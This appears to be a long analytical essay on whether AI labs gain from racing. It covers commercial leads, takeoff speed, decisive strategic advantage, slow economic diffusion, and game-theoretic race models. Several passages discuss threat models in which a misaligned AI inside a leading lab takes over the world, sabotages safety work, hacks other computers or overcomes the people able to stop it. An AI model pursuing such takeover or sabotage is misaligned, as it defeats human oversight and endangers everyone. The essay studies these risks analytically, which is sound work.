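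OpenAI's head start of years did not keep it in front. It led for three and a half years, which is fairly typical. The post-war pioneers in Golder and Tellis's study led their markets for a median of five years. OpenAI may better fit the study's definition of an early leader, since other companies had sold chatbots before ChatGPT, and early leaders usually lasted longer than pioneers.

A technological lead is hard to protect in AI because people and ideas move between labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Parekh now gives the two companies' models the same score. Labs can also train a model on the outputs of a better one. This technique, called distillation, has helped Chinese labs stay within months of American ones. Several Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run them. A customer willing to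 wait some months can therefore get something close to what the leader sells today without paying the leader.

The scarce input is computing power. Parekh reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895 billion on it and OpenAI $750 billion. Neither has shut the other out, which fits Lieberman's view that buying up scarce inputs early seldom gives a firm a large advantage in practice. Buying early may work better against smaller labs, which have to compete with these two for chips. It is also risky. OpenAI's commitments run to the end of 2029, and CFi.CN points out that the company can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing and investors keep funding it.

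Switching costs did not keep OpenAI in the lead, but they might help Anthropic stay there. CFi.CN argues that leaving Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is expensive for a business that has built it into its daily work. Network effects are probably weaker for chatbots than for social media, since most people gain little when a stranger uses the same chatbot.

It is hard to tell from this evidence how much being first is worth by itself. Lieberman warns that a pioneer may succeed because of the same skills that allowed it to be first. A lab that is three months ahead probably has excellent researchers and plenty of chips, and it would still have them if it released its model three months later. A lab deciding whether to delay should compare how it would do with and without the delay, rather than comparing itself with its weaker rivals.

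### How big a gap does a lead create?

The commercial evidence comes from a period when a few months made a modest difference to what AI could do. In a fast takeoff, they could make an enormous one. Suppose a lab is L months ahead of its nearest rival and AI capability doubles every d months. The lab has then gone through L/d more doublings than the rival, so:

leader's capability ÷ rival's capability = 2^(L/d)

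| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 3.6 months | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Half a month | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

METR's older doubling time for AI time horizons is seven months, and its newer one is 3.6 months. The half-month doubling time is a made-up figure for a very fast takeoff. At the newer pace, when a lab's models can do 27-hour tasks, the models of a rival three months behind can do 15-hour tasks. Customers would notice that difference, but it wouldn't be enough for the leader to take over the world.

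An AI that can handle tasks 64 times as long on a benchmark won't necessarily make its owner 64 times as rich, or 64 times as likely to win a war. The advantage might be much smaller, or much larger if the extra ability lets the leader break into its rivals' computers. Power also depends on money, factories, weapons and the number of copies of an AI that its owner can run. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if AI can do most jobs, the amount of AI a country can run will largely determine its economic power. On that view, a rival whose AI was half as productive could make up for it with twice as many chips.

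### Why fast takeoff favours a single winner

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a faster takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish its takeoff before the next one begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will be far enough ahead to dominate the rest. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

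These estimates are based partly on the leads countries held in past technology races. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The gap between the leader and the next country ranged from one month, for sending a person into space, to 60 months, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. If gaps in AI are similar, they will be longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

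Even if two projects go through takeoff at the same time, one may win decisively. Grace explains that when takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind can be far behind by the end. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader is six months ahead. Each project needs nine months before its AI does most of the work of improving itself, then only three more to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence while its rival is still three months away from having its AI do most of that work.

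Bostrom also thinks leaders could become harder to copy. As AI replaces a project's staff, rivals have fewer people to hire or bribe. A rival that falls too far behind may also no longer be able to use what it learns about the leader's work.

### Could one lab win a slow takeoff?

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single project could dominate even a slow takeoff, which many people who expect a slow takeoff doubt. Kokotajlo started from Christiano's suggestion that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead could have conquered the world. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. No country ever got 30 years ahead, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to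 three years would give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

Kokotajlo argued that the leading project only needs more secret ideas than any other project, because every project can use all the published ones. He was replying to the common objection that the leader would have to out-research the rest of the world combined. He gave at least a 30% chance that a takeoff like this would include a project capable of gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

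The argument is weaker at the slow end of that range. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading project starts a year ahead, but leaks and spying cut its lead to six months. Six months of AI progress would equal 30 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution only if AI progress were 60 times as fast. At ten times the speed, six months would equal five years.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo described a bigger problem with the original argument, which had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the leader is one year ahead. If everyone then becomes ten times as fast, the rival can discover 100 ideas in about five weeks, and the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to be a year ahead.

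Whether the leader can keep its lead depends on where its progress comes from. If all projects keep their research secret, the leader and a follower are like two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public research, which followers can also use, the gap in time becomes much smaller.

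The lead, L, may shrink as progress speeds up, which would greatly affect the formula's result. Suppose a lab is three months ahead while capability doubles every seven months, and then the doubling time falls to half a month. If the lead shrinks in proportion, it will be less than a week, and the leader's AI will still be 1.35 times as capable as its rival's. For the leader's AI to become 64 times as capable, the lab must stay a full three months ahead at the faster pace, which requires it to produce most of its progress itself and keep it secret. A fast takeoff could therefore give the leader a huge advantage if it happens inside one lab, but would give it no more than a slow takeoff if it is driven by ideas that everyone shares.

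Kokotajlo concluded that the 2019 argument was wrong, but still thought a single winner was possible. If one company did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for it to win. Leaks and spying probably won't speed up as much as AI research does, which would help the leader keep its secrets, but Kokotajlo was unsure whether this would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink.

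### What could take the lead away?

A lab could lose its lead overnight if a rival stole its model. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first atomic bomb. But the Soviets had to produce their own plutonium, whereas a thief who copied a trained model would only need enough chips to run it. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one commenter asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't simply copy and run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might not suit the rival's computers.

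A lab can make its best AI harder to steal or imitate by keeping it private, but then it can't sell it. Christiano argued in 2014 that small groups usually sell or lease a new technology because it is worth more when more people use it. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies could live off investors for about five years, as DeepMind had done while losing about a billion dollars a year. That was easier to believe in 2019 than it is now. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. A lab in that position could hold back its newest model for a few months, but it probably couldn't do without customers for years. Secrecy is therefore more practical in a fast takeoff, because the leader doesn't have to keep it up for long.

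The leader also needs more than clever software to dominate the world. Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Labs are much bigger now, and one that spent $68 billion a year, which is what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate, would have to become about 150 times as productive. On the generous assumption that an AI twice as capable makes its owner twice as productive, the lab would need a lead of about 26 months if capability doubled every 3.6 months, or less than four months if it doubled every half month. In practice it would need a longer lead, because better AI can't immediately produce more factories, power stations or weapons.

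But the leader might not have to outproduce everyone. In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards under Cortés and a similar force under Pizarro brought down large empires. Grace's commenters disagreed about how much this proves, since the Spaniards also brought deadly diseases and had many local allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

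Governments may be the greatest obstacle for a private company. Bostrom expects a powerful state to take over any project on its territory that seems close to takeoff, and perhaps to steal or destroy projects abroad, though it might not notice them in time. Christiano thought a company that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's, but he accepted that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight the American government if it could gain control of it, for instance through AI-assisted lobbying.

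A foreign government might also attack before the leader finished. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had nuclear weapons. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and decided not to attack, which is some evidence that a country can hold a decisive advantage without using it. Bostrom doubts that an AI would show the same restraint.

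The advantage of being first might go to the AI rather than the lab. Kokotajlo's main worry in 2019 was that a misaligned AI inside the leading project would take over the world. Kokotajlo thought a project that had aligned its AI might choose not to take over, and could instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects. A lab that wins the race with a misaligned AI would gain very little from being first, however large its lead.

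## Does slow economic uptake weaken the reason to race?

New technologies usually take decades to change an economy, even when they clearly work. If AI spreads that slowly, most of the customers labs are competing for won't choose a supplier for years, and a lab that arrives a few months late will miss few of them. But a lab can use AI for its own research straight away, so takeoff could finish inside a lab before most businesses have changed how they work.

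### Why technologies spread slowly

Factory electricity is the classic example of slow diffusion, in which a technology takes a long time to spread from its inventors into ordinary use. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. In 1900, electric motors still drove less than 5% of the machinery in American factories, while steam engines drove around 80%, according to Devine (1983). The motors' share passed half in about 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929.

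The economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to existing factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Owners who tried electricity often just used motors to turn sections of the old shafts, so the building and the work changed little.

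The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without shutting down the rest. But it rarely paid to scrap a working steam plant to get these benefits. Many owners waited until the 1920s, when electricity was cheaper and conditions favoured investment in new plants.

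Productivity growth was slow and then rose over the same period. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital they used. Between 1919 and 1929, the gap was more than 5% a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. Electricity was one cause. Another was that mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages had risen by 50–70% relative to other prices, so employers hired more carefully and kept their workers longer.

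Electricity was fairly typical of older technologies. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies and got an average of 41 years. The lag has shrunk a great deal for digital technologies:

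| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The last row makes diffusion look faster than it is. Fink and colleagues measure the lag for 4G from when the first commercial network opened in Norway, but for electric cars they measure it from when General Motors built a prototype. They also count everyone who lives within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they use it. All these lags end when a country begins to adopt a technology, which can be long before most of its people or firms depend on it.

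AI probably reaches people about as quickly as 4G did, since anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. But firms may take as long to reorganise around AI as they did around the electric motor.

### AI as a "normal" technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that AI will spread slowly through the economy. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which both changed the world a great deal. A better model has no economic effect until someone builds a useful product with it and people change their habits to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

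They argue that diffusion is slowest where mistakes are costly. They had previously listed about 50 ways organisations use statistics to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on decades-old techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed accurate in testing, where one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

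Elsewhere, more ordinary obstacles slow uptake. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so an AI has to learn it on the job, often separately in each company. People also need time to find out what a new tool is good for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, because they think both the benefits and the risks come mainly from deploying AI. In 2025 they rejected fast takeoff. They accepted that AI might be able to improve AI methods without limit, but thought it more likely that AI would gradually take over more of AI research.

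Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They now say they take the automation of AI research seriously and want to measure progress towards it, partly to get early warning of its effects, but they haven't conceded that it is close. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

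This is a smaller change than it may sound, because Kapoor and colleagues still think that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They now treat the pace of AI research as a question for experiments. The rejected papers are good evidence that AI can't yet run a research project by itself, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because AI can speed up a lab by writing code and catching bugs even if it can't produce publishable papers. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic suggests this is already happening.

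### Do countries gain more from inventing or from adopting?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, whereas a common view is that countries rise to power by dominating new industries early. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the strongest economy, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who brought new machinery into many industries. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American industries made wider use of computers.

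If Ding is right, a government that wants its country to prosper should worry less about whether its labs are three months ahead and more about whether its hospitals and factories can use AI. That weakens the claim that labs must race for the sake of the national economy.

A lab could still lose by coming second, because it earns money only from what it sells, while a country benefits when its firms use AI, whoever invented it. Ding's history also doesn't show what would happen with a technology that does most of the research on its own successor. Electric motors and computers spread over decades, which gave other countries time to copy them, but a country wouldn't have that time if a rival gained a decisive military lead in a year.

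### How fast is AI spreading?

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. On that measure, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). The share is higher among firms with at least 250 employees, at 40.7%, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

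Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last holdouts adopt them. On the standard version of this curve, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year:

users ÷ non-users after t years = starting ratio × (1 + g)^t

The Census figures imply a ratio of 0.21 in November 2025 and 0.33 in October 2026, so g is about 66% a year. If that growth continued, half of American businesses would use AI by the end of 2028 and 90% by spring 2033, much faster than factories adopted electricity. This is a rough extrapolation from less than a year of data, and it assumes that every business eventually uses AI. Even at that pace, fewer than half of American businesses would have used AI for anything by the end of 2027, when takeoff could already be over on the AI Futures Project's latest forecast.

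Firms can also use AI without depending on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, far more than in the Census data, probably because the two surveys reached different kinds of firm and asked different questions. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

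The Census Bureau found much the same for jobs. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Two years earlier, the figure was 94.6%.

The executives expected larger but still small effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. That is about half a percent of extra productivity a year, far below the gains in American factories in the 1920s. These answers date from early 2026 or before, so they don't reflect the latest models. Direct tests of AI at work have been somewhat more encouraging than the surveys. Narayanan and Kapoor read the studies up to 2025 as showing that AI helped professionals in many occupations, usually by a modest amount.

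AI labs can grow very quickly while the wider economy hardly changes. At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year, which is only about 0.1% of world output. A few industries that use AI heavily, such as software, can provide most of that revenue while AI barely affects the average business.

### What would slow uptake change for a lab?

Slow uptake most clearly reduces the value of winning customers early. According to the Census figures, about 2% of American businesses start using AI every three months. A lab that delayed its model by three months would miss the chance to be those firms' first supplier, but three-quarters of businesses would still not be using AI. The early leaders in AI also haven't kept their customers especially well.

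This probably understates the cost of a delay. Large firms adopt first and spend the most, and switching costs may keep them with their first supplier. If a lab needs new revenue to raise its next round of funding, slow uptake could be a reason to compete harder for the few customers who are ready to pay now.

Slow uptake may also give society time to adapt. If AI takes ten years to spread through medicine, hospitals can learn to check its advice, and legislators can see what goes wrong before they write rules. A lab then has less reason to worry that a careless rival will remake the economy before anyone can respond. Kapoor and colleagues point out that this time helps only if institutions use it. Clinical trials, for instance, will delay new drugs however quickly AI discovers them, unless regulators find faster ways to test them.

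Companies may also discover faults while the stakes are still low. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains these outcomes. The sample is small, and regulators in this industry can take a company's cars off the road, but in this case rushing a product to market was bad for business.

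But slow uptake can also hide faults. Developers often learn about a problem only when many people use a system in ways nobody planned. The early Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations, apparently because Microsoft hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for so long. If hospitals wait five years to use a model, its medical faults may stay hidden for five years. By then the lab's newest models may be far more capable, so customers will be reporting faults in its older systems. Slow uptake makes AI safer in this way only if capabilities also grow slowly, or if labs deliberately test their newest models in realistic settings.

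### Can takeoff happen before the economy notices?

A lab is unusually well placed to use AI. Its staff understand the technology, most of their work already happens on computers, and they don't need a regulator's permission to let a model edit their code. They may have to reorganise their work, as factory owners did, but they don't have to wait for thousands of other companies to do the same. If AI is most useful for AI research, capability takeoff could begin in the kind of organisation that adopts AI fastest.

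Kokotajlo has argued that economic output is a poor measure of takeoff. Output grows faster only after AI has the abilities that businesses need and businesses have had time to deploy them. Humanity could lose control of AI once it has different abilities, such as hacking or persuasion, and has had time to use them. The two events may not happen close together. Businesses may need years to install robots, whereas a misaligned AI might only need to overcome the people in a position to stop it. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, annual growth in world output goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, and the dangerous moment has already passed before growth rises.

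An AI could also gain control before it transforms the economy. Kokotajlo describes a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It gains control quickly but is too expensive to transform the economy at once, so output grows gradually. By Christiano's economic test, this is a slow takeoff, even though the decisive events are sudden. Kokotajlo claims only that output is a poor guide to when those events will happen.

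History offers some support for the idea that power can shift long before economic output does. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans, yet growth in world output did not clearly speed up until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against leaning too heavily on the comparison. European ships and guns were already in wide use by 1700, so the example doesn't show that a single workshop can shift power with an invention nobody else has.

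According to Kokotajlo, Christiano was not persuaded and still expected output to accelerate first. Companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so they might deploy each generation of AI in the months or years before a much better one arrives. This is plausible for software, but it is harder to reconcile with evidence that AI has so far changed AI research more than the average business. In the surveys, most firms that use AI report no effect on their productivity, while METR finds that AI has already sped up research at Anthropic.

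Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a capable AI inside a lab has little power to affect the world until someone gives it access to money, machines or people, and that society can limit this access. This is a good reason to expect a gap between capability takeoff and impact takeoff. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for factories to produce its weapons and for trials to test its drugs.

The reply is less convincing for harm that needs no new factories. A lab that uses AI for research is already deploying it, because the lab gives it access to code, chips and internal networks. A misaligned AI could use that access to sabotage the lab's safety work or break into other computers, even if it had no customers. Armed forces might also adopt AI much faster than ordinary businesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

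Slow uptake could still slow takeoff or make it start later. If sales disappointed the labs and their investors for several years, the labs could afford fewer chips for experiments. This matters much less if takeoff is only a year or two away, because the labs have already bought many of the chips they would need.

### Which reasons for racing remain?

The evidence on diffusion most weakens the claim that a lab must hurry because businesses across the economy are about to choose their AI suppliers. Most businesses haven't started using AI, and most of those that have are still working out what to do with it. A lab that can pay its bills could probably delay a product by a few months without losing much of the eventual market. The economic case for a national race is also weaker than it looks, because a country can gain a great deal from AI by using it well.

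Slow economic uptake gives little reassurance to a lab that fears a rival will complete takeoff first. That lab mainly needs to know how fast AI is improving AI research inside the leading companies, which business adoption figures don't measure. The same goes for a lab that wants a lead so that it can be cautious later, because it would need that lead during capability takeoff, whatever the rest of the economy was doing.

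Slow diffusion could even increase the advantage of being first. If most governments and companies were still using old models for an hour or two a week when one lab had vastly superhuman AI, they would have little AI of their own to defend themselves with. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would reduce this danger. But availability won't be enough to protect organisations that haven't learned to use the models by the time takeoff begins.

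## When is racing a lab's best move?

Racing is a lab's best move when the lab gains more from the extra chance of winning than it loses from the extra danger. In most mathematical models of this choice, labs race even though they would all do better if they all slowed down. A fast takeoff can make them race harder, but this depends on how much a head start is worth and on how the danger changes with speed.

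### Winning by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which labs get ahead by skimping on safety. Each lab has a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The lab with the highest score, which is skill minus caution, builds the first powerful AI. That lab's caution is the probability that the AI is safe, so if its caution is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

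µ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a lab's score, which seldom changes who wins if skill varies by ten points, but often does if it varies by half a point.

A lab values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A lab with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

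Suppose no lab knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a lab lowers its caution by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ points. But it would have won anyway one time in n, where n is the number of labs, and in those cases its AI is now one point more likely to cause a disaster. The lab keeps cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when:

caution = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

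With three labs, µ at 1 and full enmity, each lab takes only a third of full precautions, and the chance of disaster is 67%. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning no lab can do better by changing only its own. Yet each lab has only an 11% chance of winning safely, compared with 33% if all three took full precautions.

In this model, the same three labs all choose full precautions if µ is 3 or more, because cutting corners would raise a lab's chance of winning too little to justify the danger. Labs with less enmity toward each other are also more careful.

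### Why more rivals or more information can raise the risk

The model gives these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What each lab knows | Two labs, enmity 1 | Five labs, enmity 1 | Two labs, enmity 0.5 | Five labs, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous because each lab is less likely to win, and a lab that would probably lose anyway has little to fear from making its own AI riskier.

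Information about skill is dangerous because a lab that knows it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. When everyone's skill is public, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that its closest rival gains nothing by cutting its own further. With full enmity, a leader takes only 20% of full precautions if it is 0.2 points ahead in skill, and full precautions if it is a full point ahead.

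Both results have exceptions. If labs know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra rivals reduce the risk, because only weak labs skimp on safety and a weak lab is unlikely to beat several others. With µ, the importance of skill, at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two labs to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. If skill matters very little and enmity is low, labs are safer knowing everyone's skill than only their own.

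Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later paper that models races between countries, relaxes this assumption. In that model, races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them, and countries compete less when they discover they are far apart. Publishing benchmark scores could therefore reduce competition in a race with a clear leader, but may increase it while OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level.

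Other models differ on whether more rivals increase the risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the risk rises. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies firms that don't know how much activity would trigger a catastrophe. In that model, adding a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. The evidence that merging labs would make AI safer is therefore weaker than it appears from any one model.

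### Racing at an expected loss

A lab might race even if it expects a loss from doing so. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once the market passes a critical size. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning further. Two rivals each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI first. Suppose the AI is worth 5 to whoever deploys it first, costs 1 to deploy and has a 50% chance of being safe. If it isn't safe, each side loses 10. Their average results are:

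- deploying first: 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = −3.5
- letting the rival deploy first: −0.5 × 10 = −5

Each side would rather deploy first and lose 3.5 than wait and lose 5. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change this. If each side lost 100 in a catastrophe, the result would be −48.5 for deploying first and −50 for waiting, so deploying first would still be better by 1.5. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" because the loss from catastrophe appears in both results and drops out of the comparison.

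In this example, each side is willing to deploy as soon as the AI is worth 2, although deployment is beneficial on average only once the AI is worth 12. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because the upper value rises while the lower one stays the same.

This result depends on the winner taking everything. If the runner-up received about 45% of the AI's value, neither side would deploy until the AI was worth 22, and the suicide region would disappear. Tan thinks the runner-up would get almost nothing because the first powerful AI would bring dominance in every field. That is plausible if one lab goes through a very fast takeoff in secret, but much less plausible in a slow one.

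Tan also compares deploying first with only one alternative, letting the rival deploy an equally unsafe AI at the same moment. If neither side deployed, both would get 0, which is better than −3.5. Tan replies that the race is already under way, so a lab should expect its rival to go ahead. The calculation shows why frightened labs might still race, but a lab has much less reason to hurry if it believes its rival would wait, perhaps because the rival is also frightened.

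### A model of takeoff itself

None of these models includes the length of takeoff. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does, and it uses the AI Futures Project's milestones. Its capability scale runs from 0 (the automated coder) to 1 (top-expert-dominating AI).

Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. Research speeds up as AI improves, and by the end of takeoff it goes ten times as fast on the same computing power. If a lab uses 50% for capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the capability gain and about three for the second.

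Other research shares give:

months of takeoff = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ research share in percent))

Halving the research share to 25% lengthens takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months and that research needs four times as much computing power to go twice as fast.

Safety knowledge builds up over time. A year of safety work at the 5% level cuts the danger at every later stage by 64%. The danger itself has two sources. State hazard comes from having an AI of a certain ability in use, and accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a more capable AI whose properties nobody knows yet, and accumulates with every gain in capability. Together they give the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

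hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A delay lets the lab reach each stage with more safety knowledge, but it also adds months of exposure to state hazard. Gan defines the value of a month as the net cut in total hazard from arriving one month later. When labs spend 50% on research, the extra knowledge cuts hazard by about 10.8% and the extra exposure adds about 2.6%, for a net cut of 8.3% after rounding. These are percentages of hazard, not percentage points of risk. If every lab arrived a month later, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

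The labs also compete for a prize, which Gan describes as commercial leadership. In the main example, three labs each keep a business of equal value if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets a prize worth three times as much again. Arriving early improves a lab's odds but doesn't guarantee victory:

lab's odds against a rival = e^(κ × months of head start)

The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how much each month of head start matters. Gan uses 0.075, which means a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two tied rivals then wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. Economists call this a logit contest. It allows for customers who later switch to a better model, unlike Tan's race, in which the winner takes everything.

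### When would a racing lab accept a month's delay?

A lab in this model raises its expected earnings by about 2.75% if it arrives a month earlier. It gets its money sooner, which is worth 0.25% at an interest rate of 3% a year. Its chance of winning also rises from 33.3% to 35%, which is worth about 2.5%.

Delaying makes everyone safer, but a lab that delays alone slows only one of the three sources of danger. It cuts total hazard by a third as much as if all three labs had delayed. The value of a month therefore has to be at least three times 2.75% before the lab will wait. Gan's general rule is that a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if:

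value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly interest rate, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half in the main example. The lab's hurdle is then:

3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

Gan rounds this racing hurdle to 8.3%, which is 33 times the 0.25% hurdle that would apply if one rule set the same research share for every lab. If all the labs slowed down together, no lab's odds would change, so a month's delay would lose them only a month's interest.

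| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but a head start matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| They compete, but a head start doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

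Even if the labs care only about their own earnings, they do better under the common rule than by racing. They wait more than four years longer for their money, but they are nearly four times as likely to survive to collect it. After allowing for interest, each lab expects to earn more than three times as much as it would from racing. But a lab that expected the others to follow the rule could earn even more by breaking it.

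Computing power would have grown almost 3,000-fold by the end of the 69 months, so even a research share of 0.06% would be more than the lab's entire supply at the start. This growth is a weak assumption in the model, because labs that had almost stopped improving their products might not be able to keep buying chips at that rate. The 12-month limit is a more realistic guide to what a rule could achieve, and it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

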